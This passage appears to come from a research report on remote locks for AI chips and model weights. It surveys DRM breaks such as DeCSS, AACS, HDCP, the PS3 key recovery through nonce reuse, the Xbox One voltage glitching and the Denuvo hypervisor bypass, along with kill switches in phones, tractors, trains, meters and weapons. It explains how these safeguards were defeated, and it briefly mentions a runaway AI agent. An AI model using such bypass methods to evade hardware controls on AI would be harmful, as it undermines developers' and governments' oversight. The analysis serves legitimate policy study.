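Petrie's main security block uses an elliptic-curve signature, one of the older methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether elliptic curves are affected. If they are, an attacker could start trying to break the permanent public key as soon as the first chip goes on sale. The NSA warned on December 2 that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in components a device relies on to check everything else) "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

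Post-quantum signatures are much larger than elliptic-curve ones. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* lists 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature and 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA. For a chip with 10,000 blocks, one renewal would grow from 640 kilobytes to about 24 megabytes, which is manageable. Space on the chip is a harder limit. At six transistors per bit, storing one ML-DSA signature while checking it would take about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times Petrie's estimate for the entire block. Designers could check the signature in pieces to save memory, or use fewer blocks, though that would weaken the lock.

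Conference slides by Stern (2026) list two other methods, LMS and XMSS, that the NSA has approved for software and firmware in national security systems. Both depend only on hash functions, which reduce any file to a short fingerprint, so they avoid the mathematics that Anthropic's lattice paper called into question. But each private key can sign only a fixed number of messages. A common size of LMS key allows about a million signatures, while daily licenses for every block on a million chips would need 10 billion signatures a day.

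The authorizer could solve this by combining all the nonces into one fingerprint, signing it once, and sending each block a short proof that its nonce was included. Cloudflare plans to use the same idea for website certificates in 2027, about two years earlier than it first planned, according to *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* (Tom's Hardware).

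LMS and XMSS also complicate backups. The signer has to record which one-time keys it has used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. If an authorizer restores a month-old backup, it may reuse keys from the past month. A safe backup would need its own set of unused keys.

The NSA wants equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to switch algorithms later, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Petrie's permanent key prevents such a switch. But a chip that accepted new keys would need some way to authenticate them, and an attacker who broke that authentication could install their own key. Petrie's mix of blocks that use different algorithms avoids updates. If every license also needed two signatures from unrelated algorithms, an attacker would have to break both.

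Nobody has sold chips with these locks yet, so designers can still choose a post-quantum signature. A lock added by firmware update to chips already in data centers is harder to secure. If the chips' startup check depends on a weakened algorithm, an owner could sign firmware that omits the lock. Remote attestation is vulnerable in the same way, because Intel's and AMD's processors sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys. Someone who could calculate those keys would not need the laboratory equipment that researchers used in 2025. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that their operators cannot upgrade, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. These measures protect an owner from outsiders, but not a developer or a government from the owner.

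## Copy protection when the buyer holds the device

Film studios, broadcasters and game companies have spent decades trying to control products in their customers' homes, using locks known as digital rights management (DRM). Like a chip lock or an encrypted model on a customer's machine, these locks must withstand an attacker who holds the device, and far more people have attacked them.

Encryption normally protects a message from everyone except its recipient, but a film studio wants the buyer of a disc to be able to watch the film and not copy it. The player must decrypt the film to show it, so the buyer owns a device that contains the key. The buyer can take the player apart, run altered software on it or record the picture as it comes out. Console makers have the same problem, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a Microsoft engineer's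 talk.

### One copy is enough

In the early 2000s, Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* why such locks tend to fail. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from tapes passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users will be able to copy anything that is widely distributed, that users will copy things that interest them, and that fast connections link those users. A lock can therefore stop nearly everyone and still fail, because once one expert has extracted a film, everyone else can download the unlocked copy.

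The researchers also described a weakness they called "break once, break everywhere". If a method for opening one player works on every player of that type, the first attacker can publish it as a program, and people with no technical skill can run it. Most commercial systems of the time had this weakness.

Biddle and colleagues concluded that a lock's design could matter less than how quickly copies spread. Even a sophisticated lock would achieve nothing if everyone could find and download any file instantly, while a weak one would be highly effective if people shared only within small, separate groups. Copyright owners had most success when they attacked the sharing network, closing central music sites with legal threats and crippling the file-sharing service Napster through its central index of songs.

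A lock can also drive away paying customers, because a locked song is less useful than the free copy. The paper suggested that a seller might earn more without a lock and should compete on price and convenience. By 2009 the major record companies had agreed to sell downloads without locks, and Apple's music store stopped locking its songs.

### Secrets in every living room

The DVD industry encrypted its films with the Content Scramble System and gave licensed players the keys. In October 1999, the Norwegian programmer Jon Lech Johansen and two anonymous partners released DeCSS, a program that decrypted the discs. They had obtained a key from a software player whose maker had hidden it badly. The keys were only 40 bits long, and flaws in the cipher made them even easier to find, so people soon worked out how to calculate the keys of other players. Studios could not change the system without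 making new discs unplayable on the machines people already owned. They sued, but the code still spread around the world, even on T-shirts, as Biddle and colleagues noted.

The designers of high-definition discs tried to learn from this. Their system, AACS, used 128-bit keys and let studios blacklist a compromised player by making new discs that its keys could not open. A player used its device keys to calculate a processing key, which unlocked a title key, which unlocked the film. Princeton CITP, a technology policy blog at Princeton University, explained in February 2007 that a title key opens one film, while a player's device keys open every disc the player can play.

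Attackers first collected title keys, one film at a time. Then one of them found a processing key that worked on all the discs released so far. The industry blacklisted it, but in May a new key appeared about a week before the updated discs were due in stores. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) argued that the value of blacklisting depends on how long each leaked key stays useful. If attackers need one week to find a key and the industry needs twelve weeks to blacklist it, new discs are safe for one week in thirteen. The next key usually opens the older discs too.

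Blacklisting also hurts customers, because it disables machines they have already bought. A contribution to Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) pointed out that, for this reason, hardware makers would never want a key revoked, while studios would want it revoked immediately. An authorizer that revoked a whole batch of AI chips to stop one thief would face similar complaints.

HDCP, which Intel developed, encrypts the signal between a disc player and a television. Each device has 40 secret numbers, calculated from a master table by a linear formula that lets any two licensed devices agree on a key. Researchers warned in 2001 that the secrets of about 40 suitable devices are enough to solve for the whole table, because each device's secrets give a set of equations about it.

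The master key appeared on the internet on September 14, 2010, and Intel confirmed two days later that it was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Intel did not know how anyone had obtained it. Blacklisting could no longer help, because anyone with the key could create a valid new identity for each device the industry blocked.

### A lock that harmed paying customers

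Music CDs had no encryption, because every existing CD player had to be able to play them. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG therefore sold CDs that installed copy protection software on Windows computers. The software hid itself with a rootkit, a technique that criminals use to conceal malicious programs. It also hid any other file whose name began with the same few characters, and virus writers soon used such names to hide their own files. Sony BMG had to recall millions of discs.

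The software did little to prevent copying, since a buyer could avoid installing it by switching off a Windows feature that ran programs from discs automatically. One unprotected copy could then supply everyone else. The software harmed the customers who had bought the disc and played it as intended. The case bore out, on a small scale, Nvidia's objection that kill switches give hackers a new way in.

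### The PlayStation 3 signing key

Like Petrie's proposed chip lock, a console can check a signature without containing any secret. The PlayStation 3, released in 2006, ran only programs that Sony had signed. In December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow showed that it could calculate one of Sony's private keys from its published signatures.

An elliptic-curve signature needs a secret random number, *k*, which the signer must never use twice. If *h* is a fingerprint of the program and *d* is the private key, the signature contains a number *r*, which depends only on *k*, and a second number

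*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

(This uses a special arithmetic in which every result is the remainder after division by a fixed large number.) Sony had used the same *k* each time. Two signatures therefore had the same *r*, which anyone could see, and subtracting one equation from the other gave

*k* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>) / (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)

With *k* known, the first equation gives *d*. The hackers could then sign programs that a PlayStation 3 would accept as Sony's own. Sony released new firmware and sued, but it could not make the published keys secret again.

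Attackers calculated Sony's private key from signatures that reused the same number, *k*, so a vault or a quorum of keyholders would not have helped. An authorizer that signed billions of chip licenses a day could make the same mistake with any of them. Software can avoid it by calculating *k* from the message and the private key, which gives a different number for each message.

### Twelve years for the Xbox One

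Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, went uncracked for much longer. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Microsoft security engineer Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games but had not cracked the Xbox One or Sony's PlayStation 4 in nearly six years. He was right about the Xbox One, but people had been running pirated games on PlayStation 4 consoles with older firmware since 2018.

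Microsoft's engineers trusted only the main processor. They assumed the owner could read or alter everything else, including the disk and the memory, so the console encrypted and checked whatever passed through those parts. According to 3mdeb, the aim was to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make it impossible. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console.

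Microsoft could also replace nearly every layer of the Xbox One's software. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, explains that each version had its own protection and a changing set of keys, so someone who broke one version could not decrypt or run the next. The exception was a small startup program fixed permanently in the chip. In March 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to defeat it with two timed drops in the processor's voltage. The first made the chip skip a step that set up its memory protection, and the second diverted it to Gaasedelen's code. Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) quotes a report that this compromises the console completely and that Microsoft cannot patch it.

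The published attack works only on the original 2013 model and requires difficult hardware work, according to Pure Xbox (2026). By then Microsoft had been selling the console's successor for more than five years, so the attack probably cost the company very little.

The startup code had random delays to make this kind of attack harder, and Petrie's design for chip locks includes a similar defense. The Xbox case suggests that random timing can delay skilled attackers for years but not stop them permanently. Someone attacking Petrie's chip would have to defeat the random timing in block after block, but might have a much larger budget than a lone console researcher.

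### Updates and servers

Sony is now testing how far frequent updates can compensate for broken protection on a device. In September 2026, hackers released Relapse, a jailbreak (a way to remove the maker's restrictions) that worked on PlayStation 5 consoles with firmware up to version 13.60. Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation* reported that the downloadable edition of one new game already required version 14.00, so owners had to choose between the jailbreak and new games. Those who kept the jailbreak also risked a permanent ban from Sony's online services, according to HotHardware's *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* (2026).

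On October 19 a developer showed an apparent break of PlayStation firmware version 14.10, which Sony had released that month. Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026) reports that the break did not yet allow copied games because it left a deeper security layer intact. Sony issued another update two days later. Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, expects the contest between Sony and jailbreakers to continue indefinitely, partly because AI coding tools now let people without programming skills take part.

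Satellite television companies had a harder problem, because they broadcast one signal to everybody. Each subscriber's receiver held a smart card that supplied the keys to decrypt the channels. The companies changed the keys every few seconds, but a subscriber could still pass them to other people over a fast network. Biddle and colleagues observed that a company's exposure grows with the number of customers who share a key. A cable company is less exposed because it can send different signals to smaller groups.

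Pirates also altered the cards. On January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American broadcaster DirecTV sent a command that disabled many of the altered cards. It had transmitted the program in pieces beforehand so that the pirates would not recognize it. This remote kill command worked against hostile owners because they had to keep receiving DirecTV's signal to watch its channels. Pirates soon sold circuit boards that revived many of the cards. DirecTV had more lasting success by replacing the cards over the next few years, which it could do without replacing everyone's receiver.

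A company can go further and keep an essential part of the product on its own server. Someone who copies an online game still needs the server to provide opponents, a shared world and a saved character. Volunteers have rebuilt the servers of some popular games, but this takes a lot of work, and the copyright owner can threaten legal action against whoever runs them. This protection works only if the server does something the user needs. When Electronic Arts released SimCity in 2013, it said the game depended on calculations on its servers. A player got the game running offline within weeks, and the company released an offline version a year later.

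### What a few weeks are worth

Denuvo, a program that publishers add to PC games, has the most modest goal of these systems, which is to delay pirated copies while a game is new. To measure what the delay is worth, William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, compared 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. A game cracked in its first week earned about 20 percent less than it would have if it had stayed uncracked, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss fell to about 5 percent for a crack after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve. For a game that would have earned $50 million, delaying the crack from the first week to six weeks after release is therefore worth about $7.5 million.

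Volckmann had no sales records, so he estimated sales from Steam reviews and player counts, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports. Pirates might also have cracked the most popular games first, which would distort the comparison. He found no sign of this in prices or user ratings, according to heise's *Games*. He concluded that publishers could remove the lock after twelve weeks with minimal losses, and might win back customers who dislike it.

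Denuvo, a copy protection system, ties a game to one computer by querying the processor about the machine it is running on. In early 2026, pirates began installing a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, to intercept those queries and return false answers. Removing Denuvo from a game could take months, but the new method made pirated copies available within hours of release, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*. By spring, every known Denuvo game on PC had a crack or a bypass, according to Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end*. Users of the new method have to switch off important Windows protections, and many did so to get a free game.

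Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised a technical fix. Meanwhile, some publishers began requiring an online check every 14 days, according to Blasting News' *Denuvo al tappeto?* (2026). This is in effect a license that expires after two weeks. In September, Irdeto sued voices38, an anonymous cracker, over 26 games, according to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Subpoenas to Discord, Reddit and Valve had not identified the person by late November, according to ITHome's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026). That month, voices38 cracked Phantom Blade Zero less than a month after its release, though the game had already sold more than 4 million copies, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*.

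### From films to model weights

The copy protection systems that lasted did not depend on a single secret shared by every device, and their makers could replace most of the parts that attackers broke. Customers also had a reason to stay in contact with the maker, such as new games or a television signal, and delaying attackers was enough for the makers. Model weights meet some of these conditions much better than they meet others.

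Avoiding a shared secret helps a chip lock more than it helps an encrypted model. If a developer encrypts the weights with a different key for each customer, a stolen key opens only one customer's file. But every file contains the same model, so one decrypted copy can be shared with everyone. Unlocking one AI chip gives other people nothing to download, unless the attacker has found a method that works on every chip. Biddle and colleagues similarly argued that tying a program to one machine is easier than protecting a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, while the film's player also has to keep a secret.

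A leaked model remains in circulation, but the developer can protect future models by changing its keys and software before the next release, as Microsoft could with each new version of the Xbox software.

Developers of hosted models already keep the essential part on a server, and they do so more completely than any game company. Recording a hosted model's answers yields only material for distillation, whereas recording a streamed film yields the whole film. The darknet argument also applies less directly to hosted models, because Biddle and colleagues were describing products that thousands or millions of strangers possess. They explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets, and a hosted model's weights are closer to those.

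The risk of a leak rises quickly as a developer installs copies at more customer sites. If each site has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent with ten sites and 63 percent with 1,000. A developer could make small, distinctive changes to each customer's copy to trace leaks. Film and music companies have considered the same idea, which the darknet paper calls fingerprinting. Fingerprinting might deter a bank, but customers who pooled several copies could compare or average them to blur the marks.

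A leaked model file would be as easy to share as a film. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. When "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" was written, a DVD's worth of data would have taken a week to download over a telephone modem, and the paper suggested that only determined people would bother with films.

Stolen AI models differ from stolen films mainly in the machine needed to use them. Biddle and colleagues wrote that a darknet needs a way to introduce copies, a network to carry them, storage, a way to search, and playback devices that everyone has. Any laptop can play a stolen film, but the strongest models need several data-center chips. The HDCP leak had a similar limit. Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted an assessment that it might not lead to immediate piracy because using the key required custom hardware, while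 the DVD break had worked as ordinary software. The threat therefore came from a few dishonest manufacturers rather than millions of viewers.

Costly hardware limits how many people can run a leaked model, but one operator with a rack of chips could sell access to thousands of customers who have none. Authorities could pursue such a service as the record companies pursued Napster, but a group that kept the model for its own use would be much harder to find. The protection also weakens as chips improve and developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

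Delaying a leak is useful for models too. Volckmann found that a game's lock provided nearly all of its value in the first twelve weeks. Open-weight models tend to catch up with the best public ones within months, so a leak would add little if the lock held until then. This depends on someone releasing an equally capable open model, which a developer could not count on if its model were far ahead of its rivals.

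A publisher can ignore a handful of pirates because its losses depend on how many people stop paying, but if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one user might do enormous harm. Microsoft wanted an attack on its console to cost more than $600, but a group that wanted such a model might spend millions on an attack.

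## Remote limits on phones, tractors, graphics cards and weapons

Besides copy protection on films and games, some companies and governments have limited what a machine can do after they sell or supply it. The closest precedent for restricting AI on other people's chips is Nvidia's 2021 attempt to slow one kind of calculation on its graphics cards.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners were buying them. Miners earn coins by repeating a calculation as fast as possible, and many used graphics cards to mine Ethereum. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, while games would run at full speed. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of cards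 for miners, without display outputs, so the limit gave miners a reason to buy those instead.

The driver, the program through which a computer's operating system controls the card, detected Ethereum mining. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* described detection as the easy part, but warned that miners had to alter only one driver to remove the limit from every card. Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo said that more than the driver was involved. TechPowerUp (2021) quoted him describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware that would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

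Within three weeks of the card's release, Nvidia published a test driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter, so miners did not have to defeat the handshake. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies had already spread and the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because some other checks still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux. Smith put the profit from an unlimited card at about $5 a day, so a card bought at the official price of $329 would have paid for itself in about 66 days.

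An expiry date in every driver would have limited the effects of the mistake, but gamers would have had to keep installing new drivers or lose the use of a card they owned.

Nvidia put a revised limiter on nearly all the other cards in the same series, and developers of mining software gradually bypassed it over about a year. The mining company NiceHash reached 70 percent of full mining speed in August 2021. Some programs used the idle part of the chip to mine a second currency. In May 2022 NiceHash restored full speed on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Independent testers measured one card at 117 million hashes a second, compared with 85 to 88 million before. The two remaining models had a newer version of the limiter, and NiceHash soon reached 90 percent of full speed on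 them, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and demanded that the company remove the mining limiter from its graphics cards. Sims reported in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that the group said it had the limiter's algorithm and was selling a way around it. Forkast reported that the group later demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Nvidia kept the limiter. NiceHash's full unlock came about two months after the break-in, but no public evidence connects the two. The intruders also leaked two of Nvidia's old signing certificates, which other criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia's software.

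In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining. Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers the following month, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. The limiter did not end the shortage, and cards sold for well above their official prices throughout 2021. It failed mainly because thousands of people could earn more money by regaining mining speed, and because one program could unlock all of their cards.

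### Phones that a thief cannot set up again

Apple introduced Activation Lock for iPhones in September 2013. When someone sets up an iPhone, even one that has been wiped, the phone contacts Apple's servers. If the phone is still linked to an owner's account, setup continues only with that owner's password. A thief can block the phone's signal to avoid tracking, but has to reconnect it before anyone can use it.

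Phone thefts soon fell in three cities, according to officials' figures reported in *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*. Between January 2013 and December 2014, iPhone robberies fell by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York, while robberies of all phones fell by 27 and 16 percent, respectively. In London, the number of phones stolen each month halved. These officials had campaigned for the lock, and thefts may have fallen for other reasons too, but robberies fell fastest for the first phone to have the lock. Thefts of Samsung phones rose at first, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014), which suggests that some thieves changed targets.

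The improvement in London did not last. Thieves took about 80,000 phones there in 2024, about 80 percent of them Apple devices, even though 91 percent of Apple's British users had Activation Lock, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Police had given Apple and Google the serial numbers of about 4,000 stolen phones to trace, and concluded that about three quarters of stolen phones went abroad, most often to Algeria or to China and Hong Kong, and that about three quarters of those were reconnected. British networks block stolen phones by serial number, but the international scheme for sharing these numbers covers only about a tenth of the world's operators.

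Some thieves got around the lock by watching people type their passcodes before grabbing the phone, while others sold phones for parts. London's police chief, Mark Rowley, blamed security flaws for most of the reactivations, according to LBC's *Police push for phone companies to be forced*.

From October 2023 the police asked Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone reported stolen. Gary Davis of Apple told the committee that impostors might misuse such a system. He said more than 1,000 people a month already try to impersonate Apple's customers to get their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. The police replied that Vodafone had seen no significant abuse of network blocking and that a company can reverse a mistaken block. Kit Malthouse, a member of the committee, suspected a commercial motive, because victims buy new phones and the stolen ones bring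 in income abroad. In October 2025 the committee wrote that Apple, Google and Samsung were not doing enough, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

In 2026 Apple turned on Stolen Device Protection by default for all users. Away from familiar places, the feature requires the owner's face or fingerprint for sensitive changes, so a thief can no longer make them with just a stolen passcode. Rowley said in June that the share of stolen phones that were reactivated had fallen from about 80 percent to 20 percent or less, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*. The true drop may be smaller, because recently stolen phones have had less time to be reactivated.

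Phone thefts and robberies in London fell from 81,439 in 2024 to 71,867 in 2025, and the total for January to August 2026 was 19 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The decline began before Apple's change, and the police had also greatly increased arrests, so the lock explains only part of it. The police say criminals now pose as trusted organizations to trick victims out of their passwords, which suggests that deceiving the owner has become easier than breaking the lock.

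Lenders use similar locks against the phones' own users. Dion Price, the head of the British company Trustonic, told the committee that it serves more than 70 companies in 35 countries, many of which sell phones on credit. He said Trustonic can lock any phone within 30 seconds if the phone has a signal. A borrower who stops paying has a reason to defeat the lock but also wants a phone that connects to a network.

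### Harvesters in Chechnya

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership, according to a CNN report carried by CTV News. The machines' GPS equipment showed that some had been moved more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely.

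The account of the lock comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, who also said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to help bypass it. CNN did not establish whether the thieves succeeded. Even if they failed, they could have sold the harvesters for parts. If the lock relied on a command, as CNN's report suggests, thieves who removed the antenna before loading the truck might have kept a working machine.

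Deere's customers have had much longer to work on its software. The company restricted independent repairs for years, and farmers who wanted to fix their own tractors looked for ways around this. In 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that some American farmers were using altered Deere software from Ukraine. In August 2022 a researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated full control of a Deere display unit at a hacking conference. A thief could use the same tools, so restricting repairs may have weakened the protection against theft.

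### Hidden locks in Polish trains

In 2022 several trains in Poland stopped working while an independent workshop, SPS, was servicing them. According to RAILTARGET, more than half of the Lower Silesian Railway's trains of this type were out of service, and the railway had to change its timetable. The manufacturer, Newag, attributed the problem to a "safety system" that its 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention. SPS faced a penalty for every day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

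The researchers copied the software from the trains' computers and found code that stopped a train after GPS showed it had been at a competitor's workshop for a certain number of days, 404 Media reported. Another lock took effect if a train stood still for too long. One train had instructions to "break down" after a million kilometers, according to Railway Supply. In one depot the researchers also found a device, connected to a mobile modem, that received information about whether the train was locked.

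The trains' own computers enforced these locks, so the researchers could study them without any connection to Newag. They found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that unlocked a train. A newer version of the software removed that sequence, Railway Supply reported. Dragon Sector says it changed none of the code and nobody can update these trains' software remotely, according to Railway Technology. Newag would therefore have had to install any stronger lock in person, and the trains' owners were by then looking for locks.

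Newag denies programming its trains to punish customers who use other workshops. It is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for a total of about 11.5 million złoty (roughly $3 million), according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). One suit alleges copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the other alleges damage to its reputation. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag.

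These locks worked for a while because they were secret, and the operator and the workshop mistook them for ordinary faults. The secrecy also kept anyone outside the company from checking the code for errors, even though the trains carried passengers every day.

### The FBI's command to PlugX

In the PlugX case, a government used a control channel that criminals had built. PlugX is malware that lets hackers control Windows computers remotely. The US Justice Department says that Mustang Panda, a group working for the Chinese government, used a version that spreads through USB drives. Each infected computer regularly contacted a fixed internet address for orders, even after the hackers had abandoned that address.

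In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 infected machines contacted it every day. PlugX had a command to delete itself, which French police and the FBI decided to use. The FBI tested the command to confirm that it would not affect anything else on a computer. It then obtained the first of nine court warrants in August 2024, and by January 2025 it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The owners had not agreed to this, and most did not know that their machines were infected. The FBI notified them through their internet providers.

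The operation was possible because PlugX had almost no protection against forged orders. It did not check a digital signature, and every copy contained the same encryption key. The hackers could have prevented the takeover with the kind of signature that Petrie wants in AI chips. Nobody resisted, because the hackers had moved on and the owners did not want the malware. PlugX also kept contacting an address that the authorities could seize, which a runaway AI agent might not do.

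The cleanup reached only computers that were switched on and connected. The command did not clean infected USB drives, so plugging one in could reinfect a computer with PlugX.

### Code locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960, members of the US Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with a lone American sentry guarding them. The allied pilots could in principle have taken off and used the bombs. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

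The lock blocks part of the weapon's arming system until someone enters the right code. Early versions were mechanical combination locks. According to published accounts, later electronic ones used codes of six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. If a weapon with a six-digit code allowed ten guesses, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code. Engineers placed the lock deep inside the weapon, so that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass it and might ruin it in the process. The lock needs no server, because the code arrives with the order to use the weapon.

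A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Every lock helps prevent unauthorized use but makes it less certain that the weapon will work when ordered. Military commanders feared that a Soviet attack on Washington might kill the people who held the unlock codes or cut the lines used to send them.

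The Navy kept these locks off its submarine missiles because a submarine might be unable to receive a code in wartime. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Air Force launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that no code could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the Air Force disabled its own lock because it cared more about being able to launch than about preventing an unauthorized launch. An AI developer's customers might similarly weaken a remote lock by storing months of licenses so that an outage could not stop them.

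Ukraine came closest to testing whether a country holding locked nuclear weapons could bypass the locks. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, while Moscow kept the launch codes. Analysts disagreed about how long Ukrainian engineers, some of whom had helped build the missiles, would have needed to get around the controls. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in 1994, so these estimates were never tested. Such locks mainly give soldiers or diplomats time to recover a weapon, which is much easier to recover than a copied model file.

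### An off switch in every electricity meter

Smart electricity meters report how much power a home uses, and many also contain a switch that lets the supplier cut the power remotely. Suppliers wanted the switch mainly to cut off customers who do not pay. In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of the University of Cambridge argued that installing it in every home would create a new strategic weakness. Attacking power stations was difficult and becoming more so, but an attacker who could send commands to the meters could black out a country.

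An attacker who could also change the meters' software or keys might lock the supplier out, and engineers would then have to visit every home. If each engineer repaired ten meters a day, 10,000 engineers would need 200 days to restore power to 20 million homes. Anderson and Fuloria suggested remedies including shared control of the commands (as with nuclear weapons), backup keys, limits on how many homes a supplier could disconnect at once, and a way for households to override the switch.

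Britain later adopted several of these ideas. The Financial Times reported in 2016 that the intelligence agency GCHQ had intervened because an earlier design relied on a single key for 53 million meters. That year Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the revised design. A disconnection command needs a digital signature from the supplier and an authentication code from the national company that carries messages to the meters. That company counts each supplier's commands and holds them back if the number is unusually high. A separate recovery key lets the operators replace stolen keys.

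The limit on daily disconnections is probably the most useful of these protections. If a supplier has 5 million customers and the system accepts at most 2,000 disconnections a day, a thief with full control of the supplier's computers would need almost seven years to cut everyone off, and somebody would notice long before then. The limit works because a supplier has no ordinary reason to disconnect a million homes at once. But an emergency AI shutdown might have to stop a million copies of a model immediately, so a limit low enough to contain a forged order would also block a genuine one.

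The new design also does not prevent misuse by the supplier itself. Using commands they were authorized to send, British suppliers remotely switched some customers in debt to prepayment, which cuts off the power when the credit runs out. In early 2023, after a public outcry, the energy regulator asked suppliers to stop switching people without their consent.

### Chinese-made buses and solar inverters

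Remote access for repairs can also work as an off switch, even if the maker didn't intend it. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo area, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, away from outside signals. One was made by the Chinese company Yutong and the other by the Dutch company VDL. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and this access extended to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus. VDL could not update its bus remotely.

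Ruter found no kill switch and no sign that Yutong had ever stopped a bus. Yutong said it follows local laws, encrypts the data and uses it only for maintenance. Danish and British authorities began their own reviews. The Pentagon later made a similar argument about Claude, that a supplier who can send updates can send a harmful one. Ruter planned stricter requirements for new buses and a way to delay incoming signals, so its staff could inspect an update before it reached the vehicle. Blocking the connection completely would also have blocked security fixes.

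Remote shutdown could do more harm with solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the form that the grid uses. Chinese companies make most of them, and many connect to the maker's servers. The continental European grid keeps enough reserve power to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. If 300,000 home inverters of 10 kilowatts each shut down together at noon on a sunny day, the lost power would use up the whole reserve.

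In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters. The report relied on two unnamed sources and did not identify the manufacturers, and nobody has published the technical evidence. In a better-documented case from November 2024, some inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere, and their screens displayed a message that owners could not use them in that country. The cause appears to have been a commercial dispute between Deye and its American distributor, but the incident showed that a manufacturer's restriction could disable equipment in people's homes.

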